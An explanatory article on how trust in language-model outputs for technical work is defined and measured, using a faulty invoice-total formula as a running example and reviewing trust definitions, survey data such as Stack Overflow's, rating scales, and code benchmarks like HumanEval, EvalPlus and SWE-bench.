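# Trust in language model outputs for technical work: measuring transparency, reliability and bias

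## What does it mean to trust an output?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text on request. Much of what people now request is technical, such as a program function, a spreadsheet formula, a database query or a change to an existing program. These outputs are artefacts that somebody will run, unlike an essay or an email, and users act on the results, often with no easy way to tell whether they are right. Some users could not have written the artefact themselves, while others could have but asked the model to save time. Researchers try to establish what makes an artefact deserve trust, how to measure that, and whether people trust the artefacts that deserve it. Their work draws on software testing and the psychology of automation, which supplied most of the vocabulary long before language models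 existed.

Take a firm that keeps its invoices in a spreadsheet. Somebody asks a model for a formula that totals the invoices that are more than 30 days late and not disputed. The sheet looks like this:

| Row | Amount (column B) | Days late (column C) | Disputed (column D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 45 | No |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | No |
| 4 | 300 | 10 | No |
| 5 | 400 | 60 | Yes |
| 6 | 500 | 31 | (blank) |

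The model returns `=SUMIFS(B2:B6,C2:C6,">=30",D2:D6,"<>Yes")`. According to Microsoft's Excel help page *SUMIFS function*, SUMIFS adds the cells in its first range that meet every condition after it, and `<>` excludes a value. The formula therefore adds 100, 200 and 500 to get 800. The right total is 600, because the request was for invoices more than 30 days late and the one in row 3 is exactly 30 days late. The formula should have used `>30` instead of `>=30`.

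Without row 3, the faulty formula and the corrected one both return 600, so the error would not show until an invoice reached its thirtieth day. The blank cell in row 6 is a separate problem because the request did not specify what a blank means. The formula counts the 500 in that row because a blank is not "Yes", so the figure of 600 assumes that a blank means no dispute. A formula that tested for "No" would have left out the 500 and returned 100, even with the right threshold.

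### How a model produces a formula

The user's request is the prompt. The software splits it into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output of *n* tokens is thus a product:

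P(t₁, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different formulas. The probabilities also describe which text is likely to come next, not whether the formula adds up the invoices correctly. Both `>` and `>=` are plausible continuations at the point where the comparison goes. Many current products add steps to this process. The model may write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or work as an agent that runs its own formula and revises it. These steps remove many errors, especially formulas that fail to run. But an agent that ran the invoice formula would get 800, an ordinary number that gives no sign of an error.

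A test is an input paired with the answer that a correct artefact would give for it. The formula fails when tested on all five invoices, whose expected total is 600, but passes when tested on the four that remain without row 3. Passing a test shows only that the artefact is right on that input, so the choice of inputs matters as much as their number.

A benchmark compares models by giving them the same fixed set of tasks and scoring them by the same rule. Thorne built FLARE, a benchmark for spreadsheet work described in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025). Each model gets one attempt at each prompt, with no follow-up. The leaderboard covers six tasks, including repairing faulty formulas, calculating interest and reformatting names, and a model scores between 0 and 1 on each. For example, assigning three out of five astronauts to the right job in a logic puzzle earns 0.6. To get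 the overall score, each task score is multiplied by its weight, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights. The weights run from 1 to 2 and add up to 8, so a model with full marks on the interest and rolling-average tasks (weight 1 each) and zero on the rest would score 2/8, or 0.25. The overall score measures performance across a set of tasks, not whether a particular formula in an invoice sheet is correct.

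### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Psychologists first studied trust in machines with the operators of industrial plant. In 1994 the human-factors researcher B. M. Muir adapted a sociological account of trust between people. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, quote the resulting definition, in which trust combines three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that the other party will perform with technical competence, and that it will honour its responsibilities. In the simplest version the three just add up:

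Trust = E(persistence) + E(competence) + E(responsibility)

Muir also sketched a version with weights and product terms, which lets the expectations interact, so a well-meaning but incompetent assistant need not receive two thirds of full trust. The end of the definition matters more here than the algebra. Muir wrote there that trust "is not necessarily isomorphic with" objective measures of these properties, meaning that what a person expects of a machine may differ from what it will do.

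The definition in widest use came a decade later, from Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*. Trust, on their account, is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions do work. Somebody who can see at a glance that the invoices come to 600 has no need of trust, and neither has somebody playing with invented figures, who loses nothing if the total is wrong. (The wording sometimes circulates under Muir's name, and with a date of 2024; it is Lee and See's, and *Trust in automation* (2004) is twenty years older than that.)

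Lee and See called trust an attitude. They borrowed a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is in the middle of this chain, and reliance is the behaviour at the end, such as pasting the formula into the sheet or sending the total to the finance director. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the user's confidence in their ability to do the job by hand. An operator may leave a trusted machine off because switching it on takes too long, and an accountant may use a formula despite doubting it because it is late in the day.

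Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system or an output that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, point out that trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other: people trust systems that do not merit it, and a trustworthy system may go untrusted because its behaviour is opaque. They define trust as a "decision or disposition to rely", which is looser than Lee and See's definition because a decision to rely is already close to behaviour.

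Using the word "trust" loosely causes practical problems. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews how software researchers use the word and finds that they rarely define it. Some studies, including several with co-authors employed by companies that sell the tools, treat a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust. But many developers adopt AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy, so acceptance and trust cannot be the same thing. Acceptance could rise because suggestions improve, deadlines tighten or developers become less careful.

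Some also argue that the word "trust" does not apply to software at all. According to Baltes and colleagues, most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something extra, often a vulnerability to betrayal, and a program with no mind cannot betray anyone. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense. Others have adapted the philosophical theories to fit machines. The objection is strong against claims about a model's loyalty or good intentions, but much weaker against Lee and See's definition, which requires only that a person expects help and has something to lose.

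### Over-trust and under-trust

Lee and See drew a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Over-trust, above the diagonal, means that trust exceeds what the system can do, and it is likely to lead to misuse. Under-trust, which they call distrust, is below the diagonal and is likely to lead to disuse, where the person rejects good help. Their examples come from heavy industry and transport. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

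The same two errors occur in software work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes them in the review of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague checks before they enter a project. A reviewer can rely too much and approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny, or rely too little and reject a useful change despite sufficient evidence for it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also treats both as problems for coding agents, and adds that the right amount of trust depends partly on the consequences of failure. The aim, as *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) puts it, is reliance that tracks the system's actual reliability, so more trust is not a goal in itself.

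Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for a property of the system alone, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct.

A user's trust can match a model's overall reliability and still be misplaced in a particular output. Suppose a model gets nine formulas in ten right and a user believes exactly that. The user's trust in the model is well placed, but if they accept all ten formulas unchecked, one wrong formula goes into use. Appropriate reliance means accepting the correct outputs and rejecting or checking the incorrect ones, which requires some way to tell them apart. Lee and See call part of this specificity. Trust with high specificity varies with the particular function and moment, while trust with low specificity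 covers the whole system at all times. They also describe resolution, the degree to which trust changes when capability does. A user who trusts a model's loan schedules as much as its column totals has poor resolution.

Trust can also be at the right level by luck. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers count trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers make a related distinction between well-grounded trust, which fits the facts, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. In the invoice example, someone who adds up the four-row list by hand, gets 600, and trusts the formula because it also gives 600 has some evidence, but the trust is not well-grounded because the formula is wrong. Someone who accepts a correct formula because they believe computers do not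 make mistakes has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

Users' own reports therefore cannot establish whether their trust is well placed. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that a direct assessment would compare trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. The study lacked such evidence and recorded only what users thought of their own judgement. Questionnaires can measure users' trust, but the evidence to compare it with has to come from the output and the system that produced it.

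### Thorne's framework for generated formulas

In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Thorne (2024) proposed a list of what that evidence should cover for spreadsheet formulas. Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, had previously studied spreadsheet errors and tested an early ChatGPT on formulas. The paper names dimensions and suggests ways to examine them, but it reports no experiment, gives no scoring rule, and leaves the idea of a numerical risk score to future research.

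Thorne divides transparency into explainability and visibility. Explainability means that the user gets a clear account of the formula's logic, such as a step-by-step explanation requested in the prompt. This could be enough to reveal the mistake in the invoice formula. If the explanation says "adds invoices 30 or more days late", anyone who remembers the request can see the error. But if it repeats the request's wording, "more than 30 days late", it hides the error by describing a formula that the model did not write.

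Visibility concerns the process behind the output, meaning the model's architecture, training data and parameters. Thorne concedes that some of this is "unknowable" because the networks are black boxes, and that OpenAI would not disclose its training data. The framework's weakest suggestion is that a prompt can supply some of this visibility. A model's reply about its own architecture is more generated text, and the user cannot inspect the architecture to check it. Visibility helps a user decide whether to adopt a system, but even full disclosure would not reveal a stray equals sign, so the user needs explainability to decide whether to accept a formula.

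The second group is dependability, which covers reliability and ethical considerations. Thorne uses "reliability" to mean that the model consistently produces accurate formulas, which requires both accuracy and consistency. A model that wrote `>=` on every attempt would be consistent but wrong. Thorne recommends testing, validation against real-world observations, and regular benchmarks aimed at known weak points, such as prompts with uncertain inputs, negation, or a need for deduction. The invoice formula correctly handles the negation in the request, "not disputed", but gets the threshold wrong, even though the threshold looks easier.

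Thorne groups privacy, autonomy, well-being, fairness and accountability under ethical considerations. The proposed tools are differential privacy (a technique that adds statistical noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record), IBM's AI Fairness software for detecting bias, and regular, documented bias audits. Ethical considerations have little bearing on the invoice total, which adds amounts by age and dispute status. They would matter more for a formula used to decide which customers should get credit.

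The body of the paper has a third heading, user-centred design, although the abstract and conclusions count only the first two groups. Under it, Thorne asks for feedback mechanisms, such as ratings or an interface for refining a formula, and for a confidence figure with each formula so that users can see where errors are likely. Thorne regards this figure as a natural by-product of how models compute their answers. But the by-product is a probability for each token, which measures how likely the text is, and a figure that the user requests in the prompt is itself generated text. Only measurement can show whether either one separates right formulas from wrong ones. The items under this heading also differ in kind from the rest of the list. A feedback button, for example, is a product feature that makes no formula more correct until somebody uses it.

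Compared with older work, Thorne's framework focuses more on what a user can examine. Lee and See sorted the grounds of trust in automation into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Thorne's reliability corresponds to performance, and transparency roughly to process. Purpose has no clear counterpart, though the ethical considerations touch on it. Thorne also considers the input. A factory machine accepts a few predefined settings, while a language model accepts whatever the user types, so the quality of the output depends partly on the person judging it.

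### Where the errors come from

Thorne traces the threats to trust partly to the technology and partly to its users. The biggest threat, according to Thorne, is hallucination, which is fluent, grammatical output that is false or nonsensical. Thorne ranks it first because it can be subtle and has the same authoritative tone as a correct answer. Only a user who knows the subject can catch it. The second technical threat is biased training data. Developers remove overt examples, but subtler prejudices in human writing are hard to identify and can pass into generated code.

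Users contribute to errors by writing poor prompts. When a request omits something, the model has to fill the gap, as it did when the invoice request did not mention blank cells. Thorne suggests planning first, with a mind map or data-flow diagram, or writing test cases before asking for the formula, but notes that little research existed on whether planning helps. Better prompting would not have prevented the threshold error, however, because "more than 30" was already clear.

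Users may also credit the model with knowledge it does not have. Thorne discusses this as magical thinking, such as believing that the model is never wrong or has acquired wisdom from its reading, and as reification, which means treating a model of something as the unquestionable truth about it. Thorne insists that language models have no knowledge at all and only give probable answers. The warning holds whether or not that is right, since a system that knows a great deal can still write `>=` where it should write `>`. The other three sources of trouble, hallucination, biased data and poor prompts, make the output less trustworthy, whereas magical thinking makes users trust the output more without changing it.

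Thorne uses "mistrust" to mean over-trust, or trust placed in a system that does not deserve it, rather than the usual lack of trust. Thorne's three examples predate the use of language models for technical work. The economists Reinhart and Rogoff published an influential finding about public debt from a spreadsheet that left several countries out of a calculation. England's Covid-19 contact tracing lost about 16,000 positive tests, apparently because an old Excel format cut off the bottom of a large file without an obvious warning. Errors in Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office kept insisting was reliable, led to the wrongful prosecution of over 900 British sub-postmasters.

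These cases show how far an unchecked result can spread, but not how often generated formulas are wrong, and people make such mistakes without models too. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents from 1995 to 2026 and attributes 35 to errors of formula or logic. It also cites studies in which roughly one to five per cent of formula cells contain an error, so the human alternative to a generated formula may also be wrong. Thorne and Collins expect models to reduce small slips, such as mistyped syntax, but to add errors that repeat systematically. Somebody who types a threshold by hand into twelve monthly sheets may get it wrong in one of them, and a reader may notice that this month differs from the rest. If a generated formula wrongly uses `>=` and is copied across all twelve sheets, every month has the same error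 and none stands out.

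## How is a user's trust measured?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what people say or do. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) list three common methods: rating scales, interviews or written answers, and the rate at which programmers accept generated code. These methods can give widely different results for the same people.

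Trust is hard to measure partly because software researchers rarely define it. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers published at leading software engineering venues between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, but only three of those defined it and only one used an established model. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) found definitions in five of 18 papers on language models in software engineering, and four of those five used Lee and See's definition.

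Practitioners are no clearer about what trust means. Khati and colleagues also surveyed 25 of them, and 60% either struggled to separate trust from trustworthiness or did not recognise the distinction. One respondent suggested that trust could mean the percentage of accurate code generated over a long period, which describes the model rather than the user. The sample was small, and 40% were students. Still, the answers suggest that some respondents to any questionnaire about trust may grade the tool instead of describing their own attitude.

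### Rating scales

A rating scale is a set of statements that people mark from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers use several statements because the answer to any single one depends heavily on its wording. Madsen and Gregor published a scale of 25 statements about trust in computer systems in 2000, long before coding assistants. Rani, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects*, replaced "the system" with "Copilot", the name of GitHub's coding assistant. They gave the scale to 179 students who had just used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program. The students rated each statement from 1 to 7. The scale has five parts with five statements each:

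| Part of the scale | Example statement |
|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | "Copilot responds the same way under the same conditions at different times." |
| Perceived technical competence | "Copilot correctly uses the information I enter." |
| Perceived understandability | "It is easy to follow what Copilot does." |
| Faith | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe Copilot rather than myself." |
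| Personal attachment | "I feel a sense of attachment to using Copilot." |

Some of these statements don't suit language models. A student who knows that the model samples its tokens at random should disagree with the reliability example, even if they trust Copilot highly. Strong agreement with the faith example looks more like over-trust than well-placed trust. A user can also be attached to a tool and still check every line it writes. A single total score would mix beliefs about the system, willingness to defer to it, and fondness for it.

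### What validating a scale involves

Researchers validate a scale by checking whether people's answers fit the structure that the scale assumes. If five statements all measure faith, for example, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. Factor analysis tests this by treating each answer as partly the product of a hidden quantity, called a factor:

answer = loading × factor + error

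If the answers to a statement and the factor are both on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between them. A factor explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the variation in answers to a statement with a loading of 0.8. If a second statement has a loading of 0.7 on the same factor, answers to the two statements should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the real correlations are far from the predicted ones, the statements are not related in the way the researchers supposed.

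Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2024), in *What Guides Our Choices?*, show how this can go wrong for a plausible grouping. They studied what is associated with developers' trust in generative AI, starting from PICSE, a framework other researchers had built from interviews with software engineers. It groups influences on trust under five headings: personal, interaction, control, system and expectations. Choudhuri and colleagues turned these into 17 survey items for developers at GitHub and Microsoft. They received 343 responses and kept 238, after removing those from people who failed attention checks, answered in a fixed pattern or didn't finish the survey, and from one person with less than a year's experience.

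The five headings did not fit the answers. The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis, which looks for groups of related items, called factors, instead of testing groups fixed in advance. Answers about accuracy, safe practices, performance, presentation and fit with the developer's own style were correlated, although PICSE had put style under expectations and the other four under system. The researchers dropped seven of the 17 items. Four fitted no factor, and the other three shared a factor that explained only 4.3% of the variation and overlapped heavily with two others. The remaining ten items formed four factors with a good fit. However, the researchers tested this grouping on the same answers they had used to find it, so a new sample would provide a stronger check.

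Choudhuri and colleagues measured trust with a separate, previously validated scale, which they cut from six statements to four to avoid tiring people. Developers trusted the tools more if they rated the output quality highly, found the tools useful, and thought the tools kept to their immediate goal. Those who trusted the tools more also intended more strongly to use them. In the follow-up, *What Needs Attention?* (2025), the coefficient linking usefulness to trust was 0.142, so a developer who rated usefulness one standard deviation higher would be about a seventh of a standard deviation higher on trust, other factors being equal. The direction of influence is unclear, because people who already trust a tool may rate it as more useful.

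Rani and colleagues report no such check for their reworded statements, so it is unknown whether the five parts still hold together for Copilot.

### Does accepting code show trust?

Shah and colleagues decided against using the acceptance rate because it records behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. They also note that programmers often ask for code in a chat window, where there is no single suggestion to accept or reject. Baltes and colleagues object that acceptance doesn't show whether the trust fits the tool's capabilities or rests on good evidence. They also describe "trust laundering", in which a developer with little trust in a suggestion accepts it anyway, trusting that the project's tests and reviewers will probably catch any mistake.

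Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 are correct. One developer reads every suggestion carefully and accepts exactly the 60 correct ones. Another accepts 60 without reading them, which on average means 36 correct and 24 wrong. Both have an acceptance rate of 60%. If the assistant improves and gets 80 right, the careful developer's rate rises to 80% without any change in attitude. In general:

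acceptance rate = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *w*

Here *c* is the share of suggestions that are correct, *a* is the share of correct suggestions the developer accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong suggestions the developer accepts. Trust can affect *a* and *w*, but so can skill and time pressure. The value of *c* depends on the assistant and the task.

The objection is weaker when researchers control *c*. Baltes and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' argument that behaviour can be a proxy for trust when comparing groups or ways of presenting suggestions. If two randomly assigned groups see identical suggestions under different labels, the quality of the suggestions cannot explain a difference in acceptance. However, the label might affect how carefully people check the suggestions as well as how much they trust them.

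A person who ticks "I trust Copilot" on a questionnaire risks nothing by doing so. Baltes and colleagues point out that survey answers cannot capture the moment when someone makes themselves vulnerable to a tool's mistakes. A developer who merges generated code into a payment system takes that risk, whatever their attitude to the tool. Accepting generated code therefore indicates reliance much better than it indicates trust, and a researcher who wants to know how the two are related has to record both.

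### How trust changes with use

Shah and colleagues followed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, about half of whom had never used Copilot. The students filled in a six-statement scale before a lecture about Copilot, again at the end of the lecture, and a third time after a ten-day project in which they used it to extend a program of about 23,500 lines. These are their average ratings, from 1 to 5:

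| Statement (paraphrased) | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output matches a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe it even when unsure that it is right | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

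The averages for all six statements ended higher than they began, and Shah and colleagues conclude that trust increased on average. But the third statement, which concerns predictability, accounts for 1.24 of the 2.71 points gained across the six. A student may predict Copilot better because they have learned where it fails. The most direct statement, "Overall, I trust it", rose by 0.19, and neither of its two successive changes was statistically significant.

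The students also reported directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49.3% reported an increase and 16.9% a decrease. After the project, 39.4% said their trust had risen since the project began and 36.6% said it had fallen. Average trust therefore rose even though a large group of students came away trusting Copilot less. The direct question also has a flaw, because it relies on people remembering how they felt ten days earlier.

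Students' written answers, which two researchers read and labelled by theme, help explain the split. Among students whose trust fell during the project, 54% wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do part of the work by hand, as did 29% of those whose trust rose. Students who made the same observation about the tool could therefore end up trusting it less or more, which a rating scale would not have revealed. The study had no comparison group, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an instructor who presents a tool in class may seem to endorse it.

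### The Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers every year. In 2025 it asked them how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of respondents distrusted it and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. The remaining 21% or so took neither side.

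Other accounts of the same survey give different totals. Stack Overflow's blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), puts trust at 29%, down from 40%. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, reports 33%, down from 43%, and in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* the company's chief executive says about 30%. These figures may cover different groups of respondents. All of them show a fall of about ten points, so the decline is more certain than the exact level of trust.

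The measured level of trust also depends on who responds. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), trust ranges from 56% in India to 22% in Germany among the ten countries with the most respondents. A survey with a higher proportion of Indian respondents the following year would show higher overall trust even if nobody had changed their mind.

According to the survey's 2025 blog post, 80% of developers used AI tools in their work. If that figure and the 46% who distrusted the tools' accuracy describe the same respondents, a rough minimum of 80 + 46 − 100 = 26% used the tools despite that distrust.

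In 2026 the company changed the question. Respondents now chose the circumstances in which they trust AI output, and Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the 14,304 answers:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
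| Do not trust it for most tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 74 | 0.5% |

The 2025 and 2026 questions about trust were different, so their results are not directly comparable. According to the results site, more than 87% had some level of trust in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% is the sum of the four answers that express trust under some condition: 48.0 + 16.3 + 16.3 + 6.6 = 87.2. In 2025, a developer who thought AI tools were often inaccurate and therefore checked everything would have been among the 46% who distrusted them. In 2026, the same developer could reasonably choose the first answer and be counted in the 87% without any change of opinion.

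By Lee and See's definition, the most popular answer hardly describes trust, because easy verification removes most of the uncertainty. The share of people who trust AI is 22.9% if that means trusting it for many tasks, and 6.6% if it also means trusting it with important decisions. The site's summary says that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but this combines the wording of two answers. The 48% chose only the answer about verification, and a separate 16.3% chose the one about low risk.

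The 31% is harder to explain because it matches none of the overall trust figures for 2025. In the announcement of the 2025 results, 31% is the share of developers who *distrusted* AI accuracy in 2024. Most likely, somebody mistook this figure for the level of trust in 2024, although it could also come from some other count of the 2025 answers. Correcting it would not make the comparison valid, since the questions would still differ.

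The trust questions cannot show whether trust rose between the two surveys, but the surveys also recorded whether people viewed AI tools favourably. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that this share fell from 72% to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026. Favourability is not the same as trust, but it would be odd for trust to nearly triple while favourability rose by two percentage points.

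Wording can also make trust look low. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reported that 96% of developers do not "fully" trust generated code. That 96% includes anyone with the slightest reservation, even people who rely on generated code every day. Stack Overflow's 2025 results could be reported in almost the same way, because only 3% of respondents highly trusted AI accuracy and 97% did not.

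### The same questions about human and AI code

Asking the same people the same questions about two kinds of work makes their answers easier to compare. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. Respondents rated their initial trust in the correctness of pull requests by human developers, and then of pull requests generated mainly by AI. High or very high trust was reported by 52.7% for the human pull requests and 15.5% for the AI ones.

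Each person answered both questions, so the researchers could also compare each person's two ratings. Of the respondents, 64.9% rated AI-written changes lower, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated AI-written changes higher. The typical gap was one point on a five-point scale. It was only slightly smaller among people who had reviewed more AI-written changes, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain much of it.

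Another pair of questions concerned a change in which one part is probably fine but the reviewer has no time to verify it. If a human wrote the change, 19.4% of reviewers would block approval until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% if an AI wrote it. The share who would approve the change and record the doubt was 19.8% for human-written changes and 5.5% for AI-written ones. The most common reason to approve human work was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%), while for AI work it was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through all the critical cases (55.2%).

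When asked what shaped their initial trust in an AI-written change, 57.5% of these reviewers chose the expertise of the person who had prompted the model, and only 32.3% chose the reputation of the AI tool. A low trust rating may therefore reflect doubt about a colleague who submits code without understanding it, as much as doubt about the model.

The researchers also asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of 225 people who answered, 158 described them as harder, and 64 of those mentioned missing knowledge of the project. Two coders sorted the answers into themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

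κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The high figure shows that the coders read the answers the same way, but it cannot correct for the assumption in the question that AI-written changes are harder to approve.

The matched design has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Each judgement rests on a single item rather than a validated scale. The question about human work always came first, on the same page, so respondents could see that the survey was comparing the two and may have exaggerated the difference. They may also have pictured different kinds of change in the two cases, such as a small fix by a trusted colleague and a sprawling one by an unknown agent. The researchers cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work.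 It found no clear effect of the label on acceptance.

The main limitation of the 43.9% figure is that it counts people who say they would block a change. Respondents may misremember their own practice or describe the careful reviewer they would like to be. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites a study of real projects in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. The two findings can both be true, since those projects were not necessarily the respondents' own, but a strict answer on a questionnaire is not evidence that anyone read the code.

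## How is the correctness of generated code measured?

Someone has to run code to find out whether it works, even if a reviewer has promised to block doubtful code. Functional testing means running the code on a set of tests, as with the invoice formula, and most published scores for coding models come from it.

### From one function to a score

Suppose the firm from the invoice example moves its records out of the spreadsheet and asks a model for a Python function that does the same job. The model makes the same mistake as before:

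```python
def overdue_total(invoices):
    return sum(i["amount"] for i in invoices
               if i["days_late"] >= 30 and i["disputed"] != "Yes")
```

A programmer writes three tests:

| Invoices in the test | Right answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 100 at 45 days late, 300 at 10 days late | 100 | 100 |
| 400 at 60 days late, disputed | 0 | 0 |

The function passes all three tests. They are reasonable tests that cover an empty list, the age rule and the dispute rule, and together they run every part of the code. But none includes an invoice at exactly 30 days. A fourth test, with one undisputed invoice of 200 at 30 days, fails because the function returns 200 instead of 0.

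Random testing is a slow way to find this error. A programmer who thinks about the words "more than" can expose it with one undisputed invoice that is exactly 30 days late. If a generator picks the days late at random from 0 to 365, each invoice has a 1 in 366 chance of landing on 30. A hundred undisputed invoices would then expose the error about 24% of the time, and a thousand about 94% of the time.

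A benchmark automates the procedure. The grading software gives the model a task, often with a copy of an existing project, and keeps the tests hidden. When the model finishes, the software adds the tests and runs them in an isolated environment. It usually records a pass only if the code passes every test.

The usual summary is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, its pass@1 on that task is *c*/*n*, and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. Take a model that makes four attempts at each of three tasks and passes 4, 2 and 0 times:

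pass@1 = (4/4 + 2/4 + 0/4) / 3 = 50%

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, reports scores this way for the DeepSWE benchmark, where each model attempts the full set of tasks four times. A model that passes every task half the time would also score 50%, so distinguishing the two requires other measures, such as pass^k.

### When does the user notice?

Some errors come to light sooner than others. If the model misspells `days_late`, the function stops with an error message when it processes its first invoice. If the model writes 60 instead of 30, the function runs but fails the second test by returning 0 instead of 100. If the model writes `>=`, the function passes the three tests and returns a believable total, so it fails silently.

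How easily an error is noticed depends on the user as well as the code. The fourth test exposes the silent error by failing. A user who has no tests and can't read Python is as unlikely to notice the wrong number 60 as the stray equals sign.

Benchmark scores don't reflect how much each of these errors harms the user. A crash and a failed test both score zero, while an error that no test covers scores the same as correct code. If half of a model's crashes were instead silent errors that the tests missed, its score would rise, but its users would be worse off.

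### What happens when someone adds tests

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how much incorrect code passes when there are too few tests. They started from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with an average of fewer than ten tests per problem. Their tool, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs for each function, then altered them automatically, such as by changing a number or dropping an item from a list. It ran a reference solution on each new input to get the expected answer. This produced about 80 times as many tests as the original benchmark.

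Across 26 models, scores fell by up to 28.9%. GPT-4's pass@1 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the functions that had counted as correct was wrong. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. The tests take their expected answers from these solutions, so if one wrongly uses `>=`, the tests will reject correct code that uses `>`.

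Those models are long obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark. A model has to pass every test, so an extra test can lower its score but never raise it.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench

Results on short puzzles are weak evidence of how well a model can work on a large program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, instead took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers had already dealt with. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change broke nothing those tests cover.

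Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became the standard figure in announcements of new models. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

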